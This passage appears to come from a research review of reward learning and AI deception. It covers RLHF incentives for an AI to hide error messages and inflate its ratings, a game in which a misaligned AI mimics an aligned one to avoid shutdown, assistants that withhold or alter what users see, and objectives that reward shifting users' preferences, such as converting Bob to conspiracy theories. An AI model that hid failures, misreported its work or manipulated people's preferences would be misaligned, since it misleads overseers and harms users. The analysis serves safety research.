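In the CUDA example, the evaluator's choices don't settle what she values. A success looks the same to her whether the AI used the normal command or the one that hides errors, and it is worth 10 either way. Suppose she thinks the two commands are equally likely when she sees a success. She would then make the same choices if success were worth 0 with the normal command and 20 with the hiding command, because the average is still 10. An AI trained on those values would hide errors, even if its developers had modelled her beliefs correctly.

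Lang and colleagues tested both examples in simulation. They gave a learning algorithm a simulated evaluator's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of event sequences, fitted a reward to each state, and computed the best policy for those rewards. They did this once with standard RLHF and once with the evaluator's beliefs built in, setting *r* = 1 throughout.

| Setting | Best choice | Standard RLHF | Evaluator's beliefs built in |
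|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, chance of success 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | try, log errors | try, hide errors | try, hide errors |
| CUDA, chance of success 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | stop | try, log errors | stop |
| NumPy, chance of success 0.5, p_D = 0.9 | quiet attempt | stop | quiet attempt |
| NumPy, chance of success 0.5, p_D = 0.1 | quiet attempt | verbose attempt | quiet attempt |

Standard RLHF went wrong in all four settings, and modelling the evaluator's beliefs corrected three of them. The remaining failure comes from the ambiguity in the CUDA example. The other CUDA setting has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the right answer there to luck. When they varied the penalty and the evaluator's beliefs, standard RLHF switched behaviour where the theory predicted in every CUDA case and in all but four NumPy cases. The simulated evaluator follows the model exactly, so these experiments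 check the mathematics but don't test whether real people judge this way.

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs also requires knowing what they are. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return function, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred function. If there is ambiguity, inference can go wrong even with perfect knowledge of the beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than maximising J_obs. And nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events in a complex task, so real evaluators may not have the beliefs the theory requires.

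*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these beliefs with something closer to how people think. Its evaluator thinks in terms of *features*, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. Each observation leads her to believe that each feature is present to some degree, and her rating is the sum of these degrees, weighted by how much she values each feature. The developers can then attribute her rating to what she thought happened. In an early experiment that the paper cites, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. Their approval is good evidence that they like grasping, but not that they like a hand in front of a ball.

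This version also covers evaluators who see everything but cannot judge it. Someone who reads every line of an attempted mathematical proof may still be unable to tell whether it is correct, and her belief about its correctness will then be wrong.

The ambiguity disappears if Mara's beliefs vary enough from one observation to another. Suppose developers want to learn how much she values two features of her pond, living fish and clear water. When she sees murky water, she is certain it isn't clear and thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the fish are alive. She rates the pond 3, so living fish are worth 10 to her. When she sees clear water, she is certain it is clear and thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the fish are alive. She rates the pond 8, so clarity adds nothing. But if her belief in living fish always equalled the degree of clarity she saw, developers could learn only that the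 two features are worth 10 together. They could not rule out that she cares only about clear water.

Lang and Forré also show that developers need not know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. They can use a broader model, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that her true beliefs allow and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest adapting a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, because researchers have had some success translating such models' internal representations into human concepts. The suggestion is preliminary, and the work is theoretical. The hardest requirement is reproducing the evaluator's mistakes as well as her concepts, since a model that represented only what the robot hand actually did would link her approval to the wrong behaviour.

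### What the model leaves out

Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator who carries nothing over from one judgment to the next, so their model doesn't cover flattery that puts her in a good mood. They also assume that she computes expected values and makes choices with a fixed amount of noise. They call this optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as in their model.

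Another assumption of the model is that what the evaluator observes depends only on the state of the environment, not directly on what the AI does. This leaves out an AI that reports on its own work, such as one that manages someone's savings and tells them the savings are growing when they are not. One could get around the restriction by counting the report as part of the state, much as the software example treats a hidden failure as a separate state. But the result would then depend heavily on how far she trusts the report, and the model takes her beliefs as given, without explaining how she would come to trust an AI or stop trusting it. This gap matters most for chatbots, whose output consists largely of statements. Other researchers have found that language models trained on human approval can learn to mislead their evaluators.

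### Whether deception requires intention

Deceptive inflation, like an incentive, does not depend on what the AI intends, because its definition only compares averages. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) also avoids referring to beliefs and intentions, because people dispute whether AI systems have them. The paper defines an incentive to deceive by its effect on what the other party does.

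The main example is a game between a human and an AI that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned with human preferences. The AI knows which it is. An aligned AI gains 1 point by helping people and loses 1 by not helping, and the reverse holds for a misaligned AI. Either kind gains 10 if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The human gains 1 for keeping an aligned AI or shutting down a misaligned one, and loses 1 otherwise.

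Suppose the human shuts the AI down whenever it fails to help. A misaligned AI then gets −1 + 10 = 9 by helping and 1 − 10 = −9 by not helping, so it helps. Aligned and misaligned AIs now behave alike, so the human never shuts either down. Her average score is 0, but she would score 1 every time if she could see which kind she had. Under the definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive her because it gains by influencing her decision, it would have no such influence if she could see its type, and her decision would then be different. The definition is deliberately broad and also covers an AI that denies someone access to information that the AI does not have itself.

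In later work Ward and his co-authors added intention, so that deceiving someone means, roughly, causing them on purpose to believe something false. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains their definition of intention, which is based only on the AI's behaviour. An AI intends an outcome if that outcome is sufficient reason for it to choose its policy over an alternative, meaning that it would be willing to switch if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. For example, in a game where a weak player always defends to look strong, the player intends to prevent an attack, because it would retreat honestly if it knew that no attack was coming.

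To apply this test to the AI that hides error messages, suppose its developers fixed its rating in advance at the level that hiding would earn. An AI that hid errors for the sake of the rating would then be just as willing to log them. An AI that had only picked up a habit of adding the hiding instruction would keep adding it, so by this test it would not be deceiving anyone. Either AI would mislead the evaluator equally by hiding errors. A definition that requires intention therefore helps predict whether the AI will find new ways to hide failures after its developers block the old one, while the definition of deceptive inflation is better suited to finding out whether training has rewarded a false impression.

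### When a helpful assistant withholds information

Hiding information does not always serve the AI at the person's expense. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study *assistance games*, in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows, so the AI has to learn it. They say an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person more information.

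In most simple cases, a helpful AI has no reason to interfere with what a person sees. Suppose an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine with logging switched off, and the attempt succeeds half the time. If the user then runs an experiment, she gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she would lose 0.5 points on average by running it, so she doesn't and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when CUDA works and gains 0.5 points on average. So the best assistant reveals errors that an AI trained by standard RLHF might hide. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere when the person plays her best strategy.

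An assistant with private information may need to interfere with what a person sees in order to help her. Suppose a user asks for a list of CUDA versions. Only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software, and all it can do is remove versions from the list. The best policy is to remove the incompatible ones so that she picks a version that works. Each removal, considered on its own, takes information away. But if she knows the assistant's rule, she can tell from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't tell from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by single actions from interference by a whole policy. They prove that in some games the best assistant must interfere by single actions, but that it never has to interfere by its whole policy.

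The assistant could also tell her which versions work, and then it would not need to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues think the problem will persist in practice, because reading messages takes time, and people and AIs sometimes misunderstand each other.

A helpful assistant might also interfere to learn what a person wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster, both of which mainly use ordinary processors. The assistant alters what she sees so that one appears to mainly use graphics processors, and learns from her choice which kind she prefers. It can then schedule her later jobs correctly. Asking her would also work, but could be tiresome if there are many such decisions. This case is harder to defend than the shortened list, because a user who trusts the screen will hold a false belief. That belief need not raise her rating of the AI, so this is not belief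 corruption as defined earlier, but she might still object if she found out.

Finally, an assistant might withhold detail because people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she makes more mistakes when the difference in value is small. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7, so she chooses correctly about 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly almost every time when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when it is 1, and gets 3.86 on average. The gain from withholding the manual is small and depends on this model of human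 error.

They also simulated a game in which a person chooses among five products and an assistant can hide some of them. Part of each product's value is visible only to the person, and the assistant may be able to see the rest. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding products only reduced the payoff. The more information it had that the person lacked, the more it gained by hiding some. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding every product but one, which amounts to choosing for the person.

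Emmons and colleagues call all of this interference and not deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though she may be less certain. That defence is weakest for the users the assistant has most reason to interfere with, since someone who chooses almost at random is unlikely to have worked out what the assistant is hiding. The defence also assumes that the assistant shares the user's goals. A user who sees one product cannot tell from the screen whether the assistant removed the others for her benefit or to get a better rating.

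## How an AI can gain by changing what a person wants

Carroll and colleagues drop Lang and colleagues' assumption that the evaluator's preferences stay fixed. In their model, how a person scores outcomes can change over time, and the AI's actions can change it.

They build on the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard model of an AI that makes a series of decisions. An MDP consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the AI can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI's task is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the *horizon*.

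### Reward functions that depend on the person

A *Dynamic Reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, adds a set of cognitive states that the person might be in, and a separate reward function for each. A cognitive state is written θ and its reward function R_θ. The transition rule now covers the person as well as the world:

T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

The example of Mara's pond would need two cognitive states for Mara, one in which she rates a dead pond 0 and one in which she rates it 8. The AI's actions might change the pond, Mara, or both.

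Each R_θ also scores steps that occur while the person is in a cognitive state other than θ. For example, a sober man can say what he wants his friends to do with his car keys when he is drunk, and he may disagree once he is drunk. A DR-MDP can represent both preferences but does not specify which should count.

Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would return if someone ran it on the person in state θ. R_θ therefore depends on the person's moods and mistaken beliefs as well as their preferences. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developers know every reward function and how the person moves between them. In practice, developers would have to learn both, perhaps from many people in different cognitive states, assuming that two people in the same state judge alike and change alike. The unrealistic assumption doesn't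 weaken the paper's argument, which is that the difficulties remain even with perfect knowledge.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Somebody then has to decide which of those reward functions the AI should maximise.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his original outlook. With his original outlook, Bob rates a step −100 if the AI shows him conspiracy theories and 10 if it leaves him alone. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates a step 100 if the AI shows him the theories and −100 if it leaves him alone.

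The best policy under Bob's original reward function is never to show him conspiracy content, even after he has come to like it, while the best policy under the reward function he has as a conspiracy theorist is always to show it. The DR-MDP is therefore normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the developers score each step by the reward function Bob has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call the sum of these scores the *real-time reward*. If the AI starts showing Bob conspiracy theories, the first step scores −100 under his original reward function. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist, so that step and every later one score 100.

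| Horizon | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

In the second step, the AI only recovers the reward it lost in the first. If the interaction lasts three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted. The original Bob would give three steps of this a score of −300.

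Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning come close to maximising real-time reward. The reward is usually a click or some other sign of engagement, and it comes from the user as they are at that moment, after seeing the system's earlier recommendations. Such a system can learn to exploit changes in users' tastes without being told that tastes can change, because users' responses to its earlier choices are part of the environment it learns from.

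### What counts as influence

Judging whether an AI influenced Bob requires knowing how he would have turned out otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, under which the AI always does nothing. Bob's outlook may still change under this policy, and the probabilities of the different courses it could take are his *natural reward evolution*. A policy influences the reward if it changes these probabilities. An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every optimal policy for it influences the reward. With real-time reward, Bob's AI has no such incentive at a horizon of one or two steps, but has one at three or more.

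This definition is broader than Everitt and colleagues' instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. Suppose developers reward an AI only for behaving as randomly as possible. Its score doesn't depend on the user's preferences, so it has no instrumental control incentive over them. But if random behaviour changes what users want, every optimal policy will change it, and under the broader definition the objective gives an incentive for influence. Calling this an incentive is a little misleading, since the AI gains nothing from the change. The definition includes such cases because accidental influence still changes the user's preferences.

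The weak point of the definition is the inaction policy. Doing nothing is easy to define for a robot that can stand still, but a social media feed has to show something. Researchers who study how these feeds amplify content have compared them with chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion about a system. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution about influence where the baseline is hardest to define.

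### Is the conspiracy theorist better off?

Someone who favours real-time reward could answer that the AI has done Bob a favour if he really scores his new life at 100 a step and his old one at 10. This assumes that a person's scores at different times can be added together, and that a point is worth the same whichever self gives it. Carroll and colleagues make the first assumption, since all their own objectives add up rewards, but they don't commit to the second.

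If the original Bob minded the first exposure enough, he could prevent it by giving it a large penalty, but the penalty would have to grow with the horizon. For a horizon of 100 steps, it would have to exceed 8,900 points, because the conspiracy theorist will later contribute 9,900 and being left alone is worth only 1,000. And if the original Bob may raise his numbers to get his way, the conspiracy theorist may do the same, and neither has any reason to stop.

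A second example is a stronger objection to real-time reward, because the person prefers to be left alone both before and after being influenced. At first they give 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Influence moves them to a state in which they give 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15. Influencing them twice and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so an AI that maximises real-time reward influences them at every step but the last.

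Carroll and colleagues think that the AI should respect a preference that all the person's selves share. If the scores measured felt happiness, a hedonist could reasonably disagree, because the person would be happier after the change. But the scores come from asking people in each state to judge what the AI does. This procedure doesn't put the two states' scores on one scale, so the second self's scores may be higher just because that self uses bigger numbers.

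### Freezing the first reward function

A natural remedy is to score every step by the reward function the person had at the beginning, which Carroll and colleagues call the *initial reward* objective. The AI then seems to have no reason to change the person's preferences, because later changes don't affect the score. Developers end up with something similar when they learn a user's preferences once and then train an AI on them over long simulated conversations.

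The remedy protects Bob if he starts with his original outlook. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he then happens to return to his original outlook and asks it to stop, it will convert him again, because only his starting reward function counts. The paper calls this *reward lock-in*: the AI unnaturally keeps a person in one reward function. Relearning his preferences every few months may not end the lock-in, since he will give the same answers each time if the AI has kept him converted. Lock-in can also prevent changes for the better. If a therapy chatbot learns its rewards from a user who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, it may go on encouraging them when he would otherwise have come to question them.

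In a cooking game, a person and a robot make onion soup together, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job they do more of. At first the person cares only about delivering the finished soups. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who enjoyed handling onions would collect more reward. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the person takes up onions. A robot that maximises initial reward may instead keep the person away from the onions. Even if the person is about to drop an onion in a pot, which would help the score, this robot has an incentive to get in the way, because a single onion would shift half the person's interest from plates to onions.

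Maximising a person's initial reward can also lead them to lose the reward function that this objective is supposed to protect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet he will hate it, and will score each further step at −10. An AI that maximises his initial reward gets him to become a poet and then keeps encouraging him to remain one. The result scores highly under his initial reward function, which he no longer has.

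In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can get him to two only by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The result is perfect by his original standard but scores −5 by his new one, because he is worried and thinks he is still drinking too little. Freezing the reward function stops the AI from gaining by making someone easier to please. The AI can still gain by changing someone to achieve what they first asked for, and Carroll and colleagues show that the resulting real-time reward can be arbitrarily low.

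Lock-in can also arise when no objective rewards it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each user has values V, each assistant has a stored picture of them, M, and E stands for the values that would best suit present conditions. With the influence of friends and random exploration left out, the two are updated at each step as follows:

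M becomes M + λ(V − M)

V becomes V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant's picture moves toward the user's current values at a rate λ. The user's values move toward what conditions call for at a rate w, but the assistant also pulls them back toward its picture with strength α. If conditions drift at a steady speed v, these two equations imply that the user's values settle at a fixed distance behind them:

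distance = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With a pull of 0.2 and an updating rate of 0.05, the user trails five times as far behind as they would without an assistant. Even if the assistant updates its picture completely at every step, the user still trails somewhat further behind than they would without it, because the picture is always one step old.

Users in this model don't notice the problem. How much they use the assistant depends on how well its picture matches their values, so they keep using it when both have become outdated in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a fixed strength of alignment can cause lock-in, and that an adaptive one may be better. But the model assumes both the pull toward a stored picture and the existence of a set of values that suits the times. It therefore shows what would follow if assistants held people back in this way, but isn't evidence that they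 do.

### How far ahead the AI plans

Researchers have disagreed about whether AIs that plan only a short way ahead are safer. Some recommend short planning horizons because an AI needs time to benefit from influencing a person. Others have found cases where an AI benefits from influence within a single step, or where the influence disappears when the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

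A longer training horizon can give an AI more ways to influence people, and never takes any away. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, an AI trained over five steps cannot discover how to do it.

A longer horizon also gives the AI more time to make up the reward it loses by influencing someone. Bob's AI can convert him in one step, but this loses points overall unless the horizon is at least three steps. Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this to a person with two possible reward functions, in a setting where nothing is random. The person starts with the first, moves to the second only if the AI takes a particular action, and cannot go back. Suppose that, once the person has changed, some policy earns a higher long-run average real-time reward per step than any policy that leaves them unchanged. Then, for a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes them.

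In the proof, the AI needs only a limited number of steps to bring the person to the point of change, so any reward lost in those steps has less effect on the average as the horizon H grows. The advantage afterwards averages more than some amount ε per step, so it adds up to more than ε × H over a long enough horizon. For example, a change that loses 1,000 points and then gains 1 point a step makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. Since the setting has only finitely many states and actions, there is a horizon beyond which the change beats every alternative.

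The theorem as stated doesn't cover Bob, because he can change back, though the arithmetic in his case is much the same. It doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and it assumes that the two selves' scores are comparable. But its condition is easy to meet, because it requires only that some lasting change would make the person a little easier to please, and most people could probably be made easier to please in some respect.

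The third effect works in the opposite direction, because an AI with a longer horizon can take into account that influencing a person now lowers its later reward. A clickbait headline gets a click but leaves the reader disillusioned with the site. Suppose the AI's reward from a trusting reader is 3 for clickbait and 2 for a real news story, while its reward from a disillusioned reader is 1 for news. An AI that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. An AI that looks two steps ahead shows news first and then clickbait, for a total of 2 + 3 = 5, because starting with clickbait would give it only 3 + 1 = 4. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

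Whether influence is the best policy can change more than once as the horizon grows. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, inaction earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is impossible at a horizon of one step. From two to five steps it is possible but scores lower than inaction, from six to fifteen it is the best policy, and from sixteen onward it scores lower again. They also construct a case in which influence beats inaction at every odd horizon and at no even one, though they don't expect to meet it in practice. A more realistic worry is that a platform can influence its users in several ways, so a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for the system to discover how to make users addicted.

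A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. Some recommender systems choose each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. They consider only the next choice, but the predicted watch time depends on everything that follows that choice. If the developers repeatedly deploy the system, collect new data and retrain the predictor, each round improves the policy as reinforcement learning does. With accurate enough predictions, the system eventually reaches the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session. Real platforms have noisy predictions and changing users, so how closely they approach that policy is unknown.

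### Eight ways to choose whose scores count

Since no horizon removes every incentive for influence, Carroll and colleagues compare objectives that differ in which reward functions do the scoring.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Why it appeals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total, with each step scored by the reward function the person has at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Pays the AI to make people easier to please |
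| Final reward | The total, with every step scored by the reward function the person ends up with | People often judge best in hindsight | Ignores every earlier self, so converting Bob pays even at a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The total, with every step scored by the reward function the person starts with | Changes that don't count should give no reason to cause them | Reward lock-in, and the unhappy poet |
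| Natural shifts reward | The total, with each step scored by the reward functions the person would have had under inaction, weighted by their probabilities | Allows for growth without counting changes the AI caused | Gives no credit for helping someone grow further, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution as it was | Rules out influence directly | Often permits little except inaction |
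| Myopic reward | The next step alone, scored by the person's present reward function | The AI cannot plan for gains it doesn't count | Still chooses clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | The total, with every step scored by one reward function that the designers consider correct | Sensible if the designers are right | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still push people away from it |
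| ParetoUD | No total. The AI must find a policy that every possible self likes at least as much as inaction, and that cannot be improved for one self without making it worse for another | No self loses by the AI's existence | Often permits only inaction |

The objectives lead to quite different behaviour in the paper's examples. The next table assumes that Bob starts with his original outlook, Derek starts out wanting to be a poet, and the recommender has two steps and a trusting reader. It leaves out privileged reward, whose behaviour depends entirely on which reward function the designers choose.

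| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | converts him | leaves him alone | news, then clickbait |
| Final reward | converts him | encourages poetry until the last step | news |
| Initial reward | leaves him alone | encourages poetry | clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | leaves him alone | encourages poetry | clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | leaves him alone | leaves him alone | news |
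| Myopic reward | leaves him alone | encourages poetry | clickbait |
| ParetoUD | leaves him alone | leaves him alone | news |

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid problems in all three cases. Both do so by choosing inaction each time, which means showing news, the paper's default for the recommender.

Sometimes the AI should act. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants the AI to nudge her in future even when she is tired. Many people would say the trainer should do it. But the example has the same numbers as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. An AI whose objective depends only on these numbers must either nudge Diana and convert Bob or leave them both alone.

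A critic could say that this only shows the model is incomplete. Exercise and conspiracy theories differ in ways people can describe, such as whether they distort a person's picture of the world, and a better model would include the difference. Carroll and colleagues agree that the argument depends partly on what the model leaves out, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant as rewards. The critic is probably right about a single well-understood product, since its designers can add the difference by hand. This is harder for a general assistant or a social media feed, which influences people's hobbies, politics and much else under one objective.

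Most real systems fit the eight objectives only loosely. Ordinary RLHF, for example, resembles final reward if each word of a reply counts as a step, because the person judges the reply after it has affected them. If each whole reply counts as a step, RLHF resembles myopic reward. The scores may also come from a paid annotator instead of the user, in which case the direct incentive is to influence the annotator. These comparisons assume that the AI can tell a person's cognitive state from the conversation. Where it can't, the learned reward function mixes the judgments of many people in many moods. Nobody chose this mixture, but it amounts to a privileged reward.

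### Unambiguous desirability

The last objective in the first table rests on a condition that Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguous desirability*. A policy meets it if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

expected total under R_θ with the policy ≥ expected total under R_θ with inaction

Each possible self scores the whole course of events by its own standards, including the parts that other selves live through. The policy fails if even one of them would have preferred the AI to do nothing. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is *individually rational* if no party would do better by walking away. This test permits influence if no possible self objects. Each self compares only its own two totals, so nobody has to decide how to weigh one self's score against another's.

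Inaction always passes, since no self can prefer inaction to inaction. To avoid choosing it unnecessarily, Carroll and colleagues add *Pareto efficiency*, which excludes a policy if another passing policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. Together, the two conditions make up ParetoUD.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate ParetoUD with Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher and whom an AI could persuade to take up either career. The case is normatively ambiguous because Taylor the cook would rather be a cook and Taylor the teacher would rather teach. But both of them, and the undecided Taylor, think that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to encourage either career and rules out inaction as inefficient, but it does not determine which career the AI should encourage. They suggest that later work could use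 rules from voting theory to divide the gains among Taylor's possible selves.

In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is for the AI to leave him alone. The original Bob loses 110 points each time the AI shows him conspiracy theories instead, so he vetoes any policy that ever does so, however happy he would be as a conspiracy theorist.

The veto can block even an action that the original Mara would welcome. Suppose the pond stays dead if the AI does nothing. The original Mara scores that outcome at 0, and the Mara whom the AI has taught to like still water scores it at 8. Honest restoration work scores 6 for the original Mara and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 for the changed Mara. It passes because both prefer it to the dead pond. But suppose restoration is impossible and the only useful thing the AI could do is lay the lawn, which both score at 5. The original Mara would be glad of the lawn,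 but it fails because the changed Mara prefers the dead pond.

This can happen even if the second Mara never exists. The condition counts every cognitive state that some policy could produce, including policies no decent developer would use, so it is enough that the AI could have changed her taste. The better an AI becomes at changing people, the more possible selves hold a veto and the fewer policies the condition permits. Limiting the veto to selves that arise without manipulation would require deciding which changes are legitimate, which the condition was meant to avoid.

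The condition is also too lenient in one respect. Reward functions in a DR-MDP score states and actions but cannot score a change in the reward function itself. If an AI changed Mara's taste by a means that neither of her selves scored, and left the pond no worse, neither self would have grounds for a veto. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can only indirectly express a person's wishes about being influenced. They suggest letting reward functions score the move from one reward function to another.

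When inaction is the only policy that passes the test, they say, developers might consider whether to build the system. That advice is sensible for a conspiracy-theory recommender but less persuasive for Diana's trainer, which fails the same test with the same numbers.

### Can one reward function cover every state?

A common objection is that an ordinary MDP can already represent changing preferences. One can include the person's cognitive state in the state of the world and use a single, fixed reward function that depends on it. The AI then maximises that function as usual.

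Carroll and colleagues reply that this can mean two things. The most natural reading is that each step is scored according to the person's cognitive state at that step. This is the real-time reward objective, which converts Bob, so changing the notation amounts to choosing one of the eight objectives without arguing for it. On the other reading, the combined state leaves open whose judgment should score each step, so the original question remains.

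They also prove a result that partly supports the objection. For any objective chosen for a DR-MDP, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. Its state includes the whole history, and it gives no reward until the last step, when the reward is the score that the chosen objective assigns to that history. So a single unchanging reward function is always enough, and someone who says that DR-MDPs allow no behaviour that MDPs don't is correct. But the construction takes the objective as an input, so it can't help anyone choose one. DR-MDPs add a way to write down what the original Bob thinks of steps that the conspiracy theorist lives through, which the ordinary notation has no obvious place for.

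### Limits on change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, adopt the idea of modelling preference change but reject ParetoUD as an answer. They argue that it would often recommend inaction in real situations, and that such a cautious condition makes alignment trivial. Their claim that inaction is always acceptable under ParetoUD is slightly overstated, since the efficiency requirement rules it out in Taylor's case. Their prediction of frequent inaction still seems likely to hold for general assistants, because such an assistant could lead its users into many cognitive states, each of which adds a veto.

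Their alternative splits the person's cognitive state into preferences and beliefs, and tracks these and the world as separate variables that can all change at every step. It also separates the AI's actions from how the product presents them, which designers control. Preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The AI maximises its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change the person.

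One of these limits, *inner coherence*, caps the total conflict between a person's layers of preference over time at a set tolerance. Conflict at a given moment is high when, for example, someone's wants and values would lead them to act differently. Another limit, *reflective endorsement*, caps how much the person would regret how things went if they judged it by the preferences they end up with.

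Neither of these requirements would protect Bob. A thoroughly converted conspiracy theorist may have fewer inner conflicts than before, and he will endorse his conversion, just as he does under the final reward objective. Protection would have to come from Kanwal and Tran's other requirements, which are that a person's values should stay grounded in evidence, remain within bounds that guard against manipulation, and leave the person more capable under uncertainty. These are the hardest to define. Kanwal and Tran call their proposal a sketch, and it depends on an AI being able to distinguish people's beliefs from their preferences based on what they say and do.

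## Whether a change in belief can be told from a change in preference

Kanwal and Tran's proposal and the definitions of belief corruption and preference shift all assume that an observer can tell a change in someone's beliefs from a change in their preferences. But the observer usually has only the person's choices or ratings, which depend on both beliefs and preferences.

### Two reasons to leave an umbrella at home

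Take again the walker who thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. On a rainy day, getting wet costs her 5 points compared with carrying an umbrella. On a dry day, carrying the umbrella for nothing costs her 5 points compared with having her hands free. She therefore takes it when

(chance of rain) × (cost of getting wet) > (chance of no rain) × (cost of carrying it for nothing)

Suppose a woman decides each day whether to take an umbrella. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6, and she counts getting soaked as a loss of 5 points and carrying the umbrella on a dry day as a loss of 5 points too. Her expected loss is 3 points without the umbrella and 2 with it, so she takes it. Then one week she stops. She may now put the chance of rain at 0.4, which makes the expected losses 2 without it and 3 with it. Or she may still put the chance at 0.6 but mind getting wet less, so that a soaking is a loss of about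 2.2 points instead of 5. The expected losses are then about 1.3 without it and 2 with it. Either change would explain why she stopped.

An observer might look for another choice where these explanations predict different behavior. Suppose a shop offers her a folding umbrella that is half as much trouble to carry and prevents four fifths of the harm from rain.

| Option | Expected cost if she thinks rain less likely | Expected cost if she minds rain less |
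|---|---|---|
| Folding umbrella | 1.9 | 1.27 |
| No umbrella | 2 | 1.33 |
| Full-size umbrella | 3 | 2 |

Each figure in the last column is two thirds of the one beside it, so both columns rank the options in the same order, and they would do so for any hat or coat. A new forecast would not tell the two explanations apart either. Evidence that doubles the odds of rain doubles them whether she started with a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, so she would go back to her umbrella at the same point on either explanation.

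### Rescaling beliefs and utilities

The umbrella example works because the value of an umbrella depends on the weather. Decision theorists call a utility *state-dependent* when it varies with the state of the world as well as with what the person gets. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out the general result. Write μ(s) for a person's probability for state *s*, and u_s(f_s) for the utility, in that state, of what option *f* gives her there. The value of the option is

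Σ μ(s) × u_s(f_s)

Now pick any other set of probabilities, μ̃, that gives every state some chance, and rescale the utilities in the opposite direction:

ũ_s = (μ(s) / μ̃(s)) × u_s

Multiplying ũ_s by μ̃(s) gives μ(s) × u_s, so every option keeps its value and the ranking stays the same. Even a complete record of what a person would choose is therefore compatible with any belief that gives every state a positive probability. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, write that allowing state-dependent utilities without further restrictions results in an "extreme underdetermination" of both probability and utility.

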